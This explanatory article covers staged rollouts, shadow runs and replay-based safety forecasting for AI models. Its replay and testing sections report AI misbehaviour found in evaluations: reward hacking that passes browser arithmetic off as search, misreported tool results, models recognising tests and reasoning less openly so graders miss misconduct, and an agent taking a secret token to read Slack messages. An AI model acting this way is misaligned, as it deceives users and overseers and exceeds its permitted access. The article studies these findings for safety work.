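# Canary deployments and staged rollouts for AI models

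## What changes when an AI service is updated, and the ways to release a change

In a staged rollout, the company that runs an AI service releases a new or altered model to a growing share of its users or traffic, and decides at each step whether to continue or stop. The small share of live traffic that goes to the new version first is the canary. The rest of the traffic stays on the old version (the baseline), which engineers run at the same time and measure in the same way. They look for a regression, meaning a behaviour that is worse than in the old version. If they find one, they send the canary's traffic back to the old version (a rollback).

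Web companies worked this way before chatbots existed, and AI companies have adopted the practice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) lists deployment to small canary groups among the routine checks on its Claude models. The stakes are large because so many people use these services. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) calls the default ChatGPT model the "daily driver for hundreds of millions of people", and its *What to expect when models change* acknowledges that even subtle changes in how a model responds may affect people's workflows.

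### The path of one request

The model name a user selects in a chat application does not fully determine which model answers. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, "GPT-6" means GPT-6 Sol at most thinking levels and GPT-6 Astra at the highest. ChatGPT automatically switches subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 when they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. The model behind a name can also change for developers, who reach models through an API, an interface for other programs. The name "chat-latest" points to the newest model that ChatGPT offers its Plus and Pro users, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to it on 6 August 2026.

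A router then sends each request to a server. In August 2025, Anthropic's router sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts, and those answers got worse.

The service also puts a system prompt in front of the user's question, with standing instructions on tone, length and conduct. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record that in January 2026 the company changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant by updating its system prompt, without renaming the model. The application also controls how much of the earlier conversation the model receives and how long it should reason before answering. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's programming tool in the spring of 2026 to changes of this kind: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and a line in the system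 prompt that limited the length of answers. These changes did not affect the API or the layer that runs the model.

When most people hear of an update, they think of the provider replacing the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. A provider can also keep the model but save money by storing its weights at lower precision, a technique called quantization. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, cost and infrastructure as the usual reasons for such changes and says that providers often make them without notice.

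For each next token (a word or a piece of one), the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every candidate, and separate code then draws one at random. Anthropic's code uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely candidates until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and ignores the rest. The company serves Claude on three makes of chip, each with its own optimisations. On one of them, part of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and part at 32-bit, which sometimes excluded the most probable token from the draw.

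Safety filters check exchanges with the model as they happen. OpenAI describes real-time checks on GPT-5.6 that can lead to refusals of higher-risk biological and cybersecurity requests and occasionally affect legitimate ones. A stricter setting could therefore change the answers a biologist gets, even if the model stays the same. If the model has tools for searching the web or a company's files, a change in the search index also changes the text it works from.

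*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), where SDLC stands for software development lifecycle, represents a configuration as a tuple c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e). Here k is the code, d the data, f the definitions the system uses to transform the data, θ the weights, p the prompt and the logic that chains model calls, and e the runtime environment. Behaviour is a function of the whole tuple, B(c), so reproducing last week's answers requires holding all six components constant. A company that stages new weights but releases prompt changes to all users at once is staging only one of the six.

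Outsiders can seldom tell which part of an AI service has changed, or whether any has. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a study in which researchers sent hourly requests to 189 public endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for more than four months and compared the probabilities returned for a single token. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven of the ten providers. Of these, 34 concerned open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and where users might expect the most stability. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A shift in token probabilities is good evidence that something changed, but it does not show which part changed or whether the answers got worse.

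### Six ways to release a change

| Method | What happens | Who receives the new answers | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | The new version replaces the old one everywhere | Everyone | Any fault that users notice or monitoring measures, after it has reached them |
| Blue-green switch | Two complete copies stand ready, and a router moves all traffic from old to new | Everyone, from the moment of the switch | The same, with a faster way back |
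| Shadow run | The new version gets copies of live requests, and the service withholds its answers | Nobody | Crashes, delays, and differences between two answers to one request |
| Canary | The new version serves a small share of live traffic beside the baseline | That share | Faults in real use that are frequent enough to show in the share |
| A/B test | The service assigns users at random to two versions and compares outcomes | The group on the new version, often for days | Which version does better on a chosen outcome |
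| Staged access | Chosen people or organisations get the model first | Those on the list | Detailed reports from people who know what to look for |

An all-at-once release has no baseline running beside it, so engineers can only compare measurements from before and after the change. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in the company's workbook on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), calls this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in the measurements. After a Monday release, for example, engineers may be comparing a working day with a weekend. A basic blue-green switch has the same weakness. It keeps the old copy in place, so engineers can undo the release just by switching the router back, but it needs twice as many machines. The colour names vary between sources, as Google calls the live copy green, while AWS's *Continuous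 deployment*, guidance for machine-learning systems from Amazon's cloud division, uses green for the new version.

In a shadow run, the new version processes copies of real requests, but users see only the old version's answers. Google calls this traffic teeing and warns that the two versions can still affect each other. If they share a cache, a store of recent results, the copied requests make the new version look faster than it is. A shadow run of a chatbot also can't show how a conversation with the new version would develop, because the user's next message replies to the old version's answer.

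In a canary release, the router commonly sends 1 to 5 percent of requests to the new version, according to arc42, a reference site on software architecture. Software compares the new version's error rates and response times with the baseline over a fixed window, and the share of requests rises in stages as long as the figures stay acceptable. Some teams add a soak period, a minimum time a change must stay at one stage before they widen it. In April 2026, Anthropic promised soak periods for any change that could trade off against the model's intelligence. A rollback returns traffic to the old version immediately, but anything the canary wrote to a shared database stays there, and according to arc42 the rollback succeeds only if the old version can still read that data. AWS also allows for a fallback to a strong rule of thumb until a sound version of the model is ready.

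Sources disagree on how far a canary differs from an A/B test. Google describes canarying as "effectively an A/B testing process". *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the website of the software developer Martin Fowler, acknowledges that the two use similar machinery but advises against mixing them, because a canary detects problems and should finish in minutes or hours, whereas an A/B test examines a hypothesis and can take days to reach statistical significance. This advice is sound for web servers but fits language models less well, because many of their regressions are slight losses of quality, which take about as much data to detect as any A/B test requires. A canary that finishes within an hour will catch a model that crashes but is unlikely to catch one that has become somewhat worse at programming.

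### From coal mines to machine learning

The term "canary deployment" comes from coal mining. Miners carried caged canaries underground, as the Scottish physiologist John Scott Haldane had proposed, because the birds are smaller than people, breathe faster and succumb to toxic gas sooner. The comparison is a little uncomfortable because the people who first receive a software change are usually customers who do not know they are testing it.

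By the time *Canary Release* appeared, companies had used the technique for some years, often calling it a "phased" or "incremental" rollout. The article cites Jez Humble and Dave Farley's book *Continuous Delivery* for a description. Some companies chose the first users at random, and others chose them by profile or region. Facebook ran several canaries in sequence, the first visible only to its own employees. IMVU, another web company, automatically rolled back a release whenever business figures fell by a statistically significant amount.

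Google argues for gradual releases because, in its experience, new software and configurations trigger most of its incidents. Test environments never match live service exactly and tests never cover every case, so some defects will get through. Trying a change on a small share of real traffic first finds these defects with less harm than releasing it everywhere at once.

Machine-learning engineers adopted the method and much of its vocabulary. The best account of how they use it is *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), based on interviews in 2021 and 2022 with 18 engineers, each from a different organisation or field, including self-driving cars, banking and advertising. Ten of the 18 described releases in several stages. There were usually one to four stages, and their names varied from firm to firm (test, dev, canary, staging, shadow, A/B). A typical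 sequence at a large company began with offline tests, moved to 1 percent of live traffic, and repeated the evaluation before any larger share. One engineer credited the successful launch of a chatbot to a very slow increase from tiny percentages, during which product staff reported odd suggestions and the team wrote rules to filter them out.

The interviewees also saw drawbacks to staged releases. At one company, a new idea took more than three months to pass through all the stages. About 40 or 50 percent of ideas reached an initial launch, and the company then dropped roughly half of those. Shadow runs helped engineers discard weak ideas early and win over sceptical managers. They were no use for judging products such as recommender systems, whose success depends on clicks, because users never see the suggestions made in a shadow run. A sample of eighteen people, recruited through professional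 networks and online forums, cannot show how common these experiences are across the industry. Most interviewees were also not running the kind of general-purpose chatbot that came later.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a website

Google's worked example is a web application that fails 20 percent of its requests. The failures are easy to count because every reply from a web server includes a numerical code that shows whether the request succeeded. In an AI service, these codes still catch crashes and overloads, but they don't show whether an answer is right. A reply that cites an invented court case gets the same success code as one that cites a real case.

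Ordinary variation also makes regressions harder to detect. Because the service draws tokens at random, the same question can get a good answer and then a poor one with no change to the system. Anthropic found that with one of its 2025 faults, the same prompt might work perfectly on one request and fail on the next, which looks much like normal variation from the outside. Variation is greater with agents, programs in which a model takes many steps and uses tools. In *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) compared recorded agent sessions with new live runs, which had up to 4.98 times as many input tokens at the 95th percentile. They list distinguishing real regressions from such variation as a separate task once a system is live.

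A pass therefore has to be a statistical judgment. In Alenezi's notation, a team chooses a set of test cases D, several measures m₁ to m_J (such as accuracy, response time and rate of toxic answers) and a tolerance τ for each. A configuration c is acceptable if every measure of its behaviour on those cases, m_j(B(c), D), stays within its tolerance τ_j. The team sees only a sample of the system's behaviour, so it needs a decision rule with a known error rate. A rule is sound at level δ if it accepts an unacceptable configuration with probability at most δ. This definition assumes that the measures can be computed, which is the hard part for many AI products.

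Computing accuracy requires labels, which record the correct answers. One engineer in the study by Shankar and colleagues, who worked in finance, said that feedback on live predictions was always at least two weeks late and sometimes never came. Recommender systems are an exception, because clicks arrive within seconds. For most of an open-ended chatbot's answers, nobody ever establishes what a correct answer would have been. Companies therefore use proxy metrics, which are quickly measured quantities, such as thumbs-up votes, that stand in for the quality they care about.

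Without labels, faults can go unnoticed. Another interviewee recalled a code change that reversed the correct answers used for training, which a reviewer happened to notice. If the change had gone live, it would have lowered accuracy only slightly, and the engineer could think of no way to find it "besides someone just curiously reading the code". A later version of the study states the general point in its title, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024).

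Models can also get worse without being updated, because users' questions and the facts of the world move away from the training data. This is another reason to run the baseline at the same time as the canary. Both versions then receive questions from the same period, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the change. But the comparison doesn't show a decline that affects both versions equally, which is why Google advises teams to keep absolute targets as well.

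### Catching faults and limiting misuse

So far this section has dealt with faults in a new version, which companies hope to notice while few people are affected. Companies also restrict new models because some people would use the models' intended abilities for harm. Through its Daybreak Red programme, OpenAI gives customers who apply and are separately approved access to models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it trained for authorised work like reproducing software vulnerabilities and validating exploits. A comparison with a baseline would not flag the risk of misuse as a regression, because the risk comes from the model working well.

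Finding faults and preventing misuse call for different first users. To find faults, a company wants a random share of traffic, because it resembles the traffic the model will get next. A random share is a poor guard against misuse, since it admits attackers in the same proportion as everyone else, and one determined attacker may be enough to cause harm. An approved list keeps most attackers out, but the people on it are specialists with unusual questions, so a month without problems among them is weak evidence of how the model will treat the general public. A successful canary expands until it serves everyone, whereas a restriction against misuse may have to stay for as long as the capability is dangerous.

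Many gradual releases are of a third kind, in which computing capacity and subscription pricing can fully explain the schedule. OpenAI offered GPT-6 in ChatGPT's chat mode to eligible paying accounts while free users received GPT-5.6 Luna. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, will reach users' accounts over time. From the outside, such a release looks just like a canary release, but it protects users from faults only if someone is comparing the new version with the old one and has the authority to stop the release.

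## Testing a new model on past and copied traffic before anyone is served

A company can compare a new model with the old one before serving the new model to any users, by running it on requests people have already sent. It can copy live requests to the new model as they arrive (a shadow run) or regenerate the answers in stored conversations (a replay). Both methods use real requests, and the people who sent them never see the new model's answers. This protects users from bad answers but also causes many of the methods' limits.

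### Shadow runs

The router sends the new version a copy of each request, or of a sample of them, with the same system prompt and the same conversation so far. When the user writes again, the next copy includes the old version's last answer. Engineers can compare the two versions' records to see whether the new version crashed, how long it took and how many tokens it used. They can also ask human reviewers or another model which answer is better.

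In a shadow run, the old model writes every reply that users see, so each comparison covers a single reply from the new model. Suppose the new model misreads a question about a tax form. A real user would object, and the next few messages would show whether the model corrects itself or defends its mistake. In the shadow run, the new model's next turn follows the old model's correct answer, so the user has no mistake to object to. Habits that develop over a long exchange, such as increasing flattery, are also hard to see because the new model wrote none of the earlier replies.

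Copied requests can also repeat actions that a model takes through tools. If both versions can send email, for example, the same message may go out twice. Engineers must either block the new version's tool calls or supply simulated results. Blocking is simple and safe, but it stops an agent at its first tool call, so engineers learn nothing about the rest of the task.

A replay has the same weaknesses but is more convenient, because engineers can choose the conversations, repeat the run after each change to the model and take as long as they need.

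### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presented a replay method that the company calls Deployment Simulation. Most safety tests use prompts that someone chose because they are difficult. They show what a model does under pressure, but they are a poor guide to how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

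1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent user messages from the old model's traffic. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. A grading model counts how often each listed misbehaviour occurs. This rate is the forecast.
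5. After release, researchers run the same grader on the new model's real traffic and compare the observed rate with the forecast.

In the paper, X is the candidate model and Y is the old one. The researchers have X complete conversations taken from Y and measure how often misbehaviour c occurs. They use this rate, r_c(X → Y), to estimate r_c(X), the rate once X is in service.

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which reason at length before answering. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours: eleven kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and nine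 others mostly related to honesty, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model had not.

For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team made its forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

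### How accurate the forecasts were

The easiest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Across three releases and nine kinds of disallowed content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent). OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 (54 percent). Three of that test's six misses were in the extremism category, where its prompts had drawn no violations from any of the models and so gave no direction. Across all the tracked behaviours, including those the existing test does not cover, the simulation was right for 84 percent of changes that large.

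Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The researchers measure the error between two rates as max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁), so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. That was the median error. OpenAI puts the largest errors at roughly ten times, and one forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. A selection of the GPT-5.4 results shows how uneven they were:

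| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
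| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best in the first row, where false reports about tools more than tripled and the simulation predicted the new figure almost exactly. In the last three rows, the simulation predicted a fall from the old rate, but the real rate rose.

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler ones, using a preregistered score. If K of N replies show a behaviour, a forecast p scores −(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)), so a forecast scores badly if it made the observed count improbable. The simulation did better than rates estimated from the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p-value 0.047). The researchers corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

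The other baseline was the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation did not beat it overall. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI emphasises the first group, which is reasonable because a company most needs warning of large changes. But a forecast of no change is necessarily off by a factor of at least 1.5 in that group, and a team deciding whether to launch can't yet know which categories belong to it.

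The researchers traced much of the error by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one did not, and the mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The main suspected cause was that the replay used a different sampling pipeline from the one that served users, a difference the team has since corrected. A shadow run can avoid this problem if the copied requests go through the same pipeline as live traffic.

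OpenAI has since used the method for a launch. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), staff replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared the two simulations. Faults in the simulation then affect both results, much as a canary and its baseline share the same day's traffic. The comparison predicted a 40 percent rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, and a fall of about 40 percent in harmful mental-health responses. OpenAI judged the rise acceptable. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was now a factor of 1.2. However, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against the outcomes, and such checks are one of the method's main advantages over ordinary tests.

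### Calculator hacking

The simulation is also meant to find misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test for. In the ChatGPT traffic they studied, the researchers found only one new kind, "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers intended.

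When the researchers later ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, it found calculator hacking. The older conversations did not contain this behaviour, but the simulated replies did because the candidate model had written them. An ordinary set of tests would have needed someone to imagine the fault first. Still, this is a single retrospective success with a fairly common fault. The team later underestimated the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21, so an audit can discover a problem even when the simulation poorly predicts how common it will be.

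### Models that recognise a test

Evidence from before release is weaker if the model can tell it is being tested. A model might refuse a harmful request because an examiner seems to be watching, then comply with the same request from a user. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) note in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of tests on current models.

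Williams and colleagues showed complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 5.4 percent of real traffic and 5.1 percent of simulated traffic as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100 percent of traditional evaluations. The giveaways were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or instructions to produce a file called solution.py. Some of the mislabelled real conversations came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

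The researchers also checked the model's written reasoning for signs of awareness by counting "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer. It occurred in 0.12 percent of real conversations and 0.076 percent of simulated ones, compared with 62 percent of samples in tests for scheming and 76 percent in tests for reward hacking. For ordinary chat, replay therefore largely removes the cues a model could use to recognize a test.

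### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replay is much harder with agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and many of them read or edit files, databases or websites that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the researchers want to forecast.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model invent the tool's response. In an experiment with about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the researchers supplied this simulator with four aids:

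- the record of the original task, so that an identical call can get an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

To test realism, a judge model compared one real and one simulated run and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all four, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The result may slightly overstate the realism, since GPT-5.4 served as both simulator and judge, and a model could miss unnatural details in its own output.

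OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using this approach on the company's newest flagship. On 54,218 past coding tasks, monitors flagged 34 of Astra's runs for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on the same tasks. In one flagged run, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages. Astra had fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials.

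The simulation was less convincing this time. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in 42.6 percent of comparisons. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. Because the original traffic came from a mixture of models, OpenAI gives more weight to the judge's result. OpenAI also repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it can only exclude awareness that the models put into words.

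The problem was much worse in purpose-built tests. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra stated awareness of being tested in 50.6 percent of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this awareness, and because Apollo had only a few days of access, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

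### Can outsiders check the results?

OpenAI invented this method, ran it on private data, graded the results with its own models and assessed the method's accuracy itself. The researchers did publish findings that count against them, including that the method failed to beat the no-change forecast and that a transcription error had favoured it. Independent replications are hard to find. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* summarised the paper without testing its claims. A company would need its own large store of conversations to repeat the central experiment. Williams and colleagues encourage other AI developers to try a related test of how well public data predicts their own models' behaviour.

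Their public data came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access and agreed to publication. Forecasts based on about 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9 percent of the time. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

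Public chat data work much less well for agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected with agents than in the others. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of their WildChat sample had at most two user messages. They also ranked 15 models from four companies by replaying 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the two rankings agreed closely on their order. Sheahan and Carroll are not sure why. Both methods may detect a general tendency to behave safely, or mainly common failings such as overconfidence.

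An outside group can therefore run this kind of test on any model it can access, but it still needs the developer's private traffic to check whether the forecasts came true.

### Faults that need a live stage

Some faults are too rare to show up in a replay. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would soon produce it. Pernice and Aranguri have estimated rare harmful behaviours with 30 times fewer samples by blending a model with a less safety-trained version of itself. They demonstrated this on a small model, Qwen 3 4B, and someone still has to suspect a behaviour before estimating how often it occurs. A small canary may also miss rare faults, so they may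 first appear well into a wide release.

Other faults depend on how people use the new model. Old conversations contain few of the requests that users stopped making because the old model handled them badly. If the new model handles these requests better, they will return, perhaps along with new kinds of misuse. Using the most recent conversations reduces the effect of ordinary drift in what people ask, but those conversations don't include requests that nobody has made yet.

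Replaying single replies also cannot show how a user's relationship with a model develops. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. Those estimates were of average rates of misbehaviour, so the result is little evidence about a user who comes to depend on a chatbot over several weeks. OpenAI runs long test conversations on mental health and emotional reliance, with simulated users who adapt to the model's answers. It deliberately makes these conversations difficult, so their failure rates are not estimates for normal use.

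A flaw in the graders could distort both the replay and the comparison after release. A grader can detect some kinds of deception only by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misconduct than earlier models' reasoning. If a model stops writing down its intentions, the forecast rate of deception will fall even if its conduct stays the same. The observed rate will also fall, because the same grader measures it, so the forecast will seem accurate. Complaints from deceived users would be independent evidence, but they come only from live use.

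A replay on separate machines will also miss faults in the live service, such as the routing error that made some of Anthropic's answers worse in 2025. A shadow run can catch some of these faults if the copied requests follow the same path as the originals. Long-running agents also need live trials because their failures can emerge from a long series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of one such model after incidents in use and built new tests from the failures it had observed. Improving the model's results on those tests made it behave more safely after it was redeployed, but OpenAI had needed the incidents to know what to test.

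## How splitting traffic limits harm, and which harms it does not limit

A canary release, unlike a replay or a shadow run, gives real users answers from a model that may be faulty. The number of people a faulty model harms depends on its share of traffic and on how long the company takes to notice the fault and withdraw the model.

### Who gets the new version

The simplest router would send each request to the canary with a probability of 1%. This works badly for a chatbot because one model could answer a user's first message and the other could answer the second. Google describes the same problem for web services, where the canary's response to one request may change what the client sends next, and that next request may go to the old version. The canary then affects the old version's measurements, which engineers are comparing with the canary's. In a chat, the effect is direct because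 each model receives the whole conversation so far.

Services therefore commonly assign users, instead of requests, to versions using a hash function. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The router hashes the user's account number together with a label for the current release, then takes the remainder after dividing by 10,000. Users with a remainder below 100 make up a 1 percent canary. The router needs no list of members, and each user stays on one version across conversations and devices. To widen the canary to 5 percent, engineers raise the threshold to 500, which keeps the first group and adds new people. The next release gets a new label, which selects a different group, so the same users don't get every faulty version first.

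Assigning traffic by user has drawbacks. Some people send hundreds of requests a day, so 1 percent of users may produce much more or less than 1 percent of the traffic. A thousand requests from ten people are also weaker evidence than a thousand requests from a thousand people. A single API account may belong to a company with a million users, and hashing the account number would move them all at once. Engineers can hash the conversation's identifier instead, which keeps each conversation on one version but lets a user get both versions on the same day. Under either scheme, a rollback interrupts conversations, and the old model continues from the canary's answers as if it had generated them.

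Other companies expand a release by region. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a paper on a large conversational assistant, describes a replay that no user saw, then a low-traffic canary with immediate fallback, then expansion by region and language. Expanding by region confines a fault to one region at first, but engineers may learn little from one region about users in the next.

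### Steps, soak periods and the rule for moving on

A typical schedule raises the new version's share of traffic from 1 percent to 5, 25 and finally 100. Google recommends matching the measurements to each step. At the start, engineers don't yet know how the new version behaves, so they expose a small group and watch for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes. Larger groups later provide enough data for measures that vary more.

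Each step lasts for a soak period, whose recommended length varies. For changes to prompts, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5 to 10 percent of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. Google doesn't recommend a specific length but lists what the period has to cover. Performance faults usually appear under heavy load, so a canary that runs only at night can miss them. If a single job takes hours, as video encoding can, the canary must last at least as long as one job, and the same reasoning applies to AI agents. But a team that releases every day can't run week-long canaries without overlapping them, and Google strongly advises against overlap because each canary can contaminate the other's measurements.

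The measurements must also fit inside the soak period. In one of Google's examples, engineers judge a 30-minute canary by the number of errors in the past hour. That count includes errors from before the canary began, so they may reject a sound release because of an unrelated event.

At the end of each period, a person or an automated system must decide whether to continue the rollout. Google's internal tool, described in *Canary analysis* (2018), tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control group, not whether the service is healthy in absolute terms. This comparison requires engineers to measure the two versions separately. If a 5 percent canary fails 20 percent of its requests, the error rate for the whole service rises by only 1 percentage point, which can look like ordinary noise. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which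 a candidate must stay within agreed limits for a full period at the largest canary share before it takes all traffic. The rule would apply to changes in weights, serving software, quantization and hardware.

Comparing the new version with the old one is less reliable when a team retrains a model because the world has changed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the data keep shifting during the canary, and that the same shift may have corrupted the new version. Rolling back may not be safe either, since the team was replacing the old version because of that change. The paper says researchers have given this problem little formal treatment, and calls the usual choices of window and rollback margin "operational folklore".

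### Canary releases on Amazon SageMaker

The documentation for SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for building and running machine-learning models, shows these choices as settings. To update a model, SageMaker starts a second fleet of machines with the new version. The example in AWS's *Use canary traffic shifting* uses 30 percent of the new fleet as the canary. If no alarm goes off within ten minutes, SageMaker moves all remaining traffic to the new fleet and later shuts down the old one. If an alarm goes off, it returns all traffic to the old fleet. The example in AWS's *Use linear traffic shifting* moves traffic in five steps of 20 percent, with a five-minute wait after each.

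AWS's *TrafficRoutingConfig* limits the wait between steps to 3,600 seconds (one hour), so a team that wants a 24-hour soak must arrange it another way. Automatic rollback works only if the customer has set up alarms. The samples in AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* use error rates and response times, and customers can add other measures.

The sample alarms also show how easily settings can conflict. One averages errors across both fleets, which dilutes the canary's errors, and covers the two most recent ten-minute periods. If both periods must be bad to trigger the alarm, the errors have to last about 20 minutes. By then, a canary with the ten-minute wait from AWS's other example would already have become a full release. AWS offers the samples as starting points for customers to adjust. According to AWS's *Deployment guardrails exclusions*, models that run in containers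 from its marketplace or on its Inf1 machines get no canary and switch all at once, with no final waiting period.

Once SageMaker has shut down the old fleet, engineers have to deploy the old version again as they would a new one. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* describes an assistant whose team kept the previous system available throughout the migration. The team also logged the parts of the new system separately, so that operators could roll back a faulty part and leave the rest in place.

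### The harm done before a rollback

Suppose a service handles N requests a day and sends a share p of them to the canary. The new version causes harm in a proportion r of the requests it answers, beyond any harm the old version would have caused. Engineers need n canary requests to distinguish the fault from ordinary variation, and n is larger for rarer faults. Returning the traffic to the old version then takes another D days, because signals arrive late and both the decision and the rollback take time.

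The canary receives N·p requests a day, so it takes n/(N·p) days to collect n of them. In that time the new version harms r·n requests. The size of the canary makes no difference here, since a smaller one collects the same number more slowly. During the delay, the new version harms another r·N·p·D requests. The total is

H = r·n + r·N·p·D

and only the second term falls when the share is smaller. With N = 10 million, r = 0.1 percent, n = 43,000 and D = 1, the results are:

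| Canary share | Time to collect n requests | Harmed in that time | Harmed during the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.3 days | 43 | 10 | 53 |
| 1% | 10 hours | 43 | 100 | 143 |
| 5% | 2 hours | 43 | 500 | 543 |
| 25% | 25 minutes | 43 | 2,500 | 2,543 |
| 100% | 6 minutes | 43 | 10,000 | 10,043 |

A 1 percent canary avoids nearly 99 percent of the harm of a full release. Cutting the share to 0.1 percent spares only 90 more requests and adds almost four days of waiting. The harm from the first n requests equals the harm during the delay D when p = n/(N·D), which is 0.43 percent here, and making the canary much smaller than that prevents little further harm. Shortening the delay also reduces harm. If D fell from a day to an hour, a full release would harm about 460 requests and a 1 percent canary about 47.

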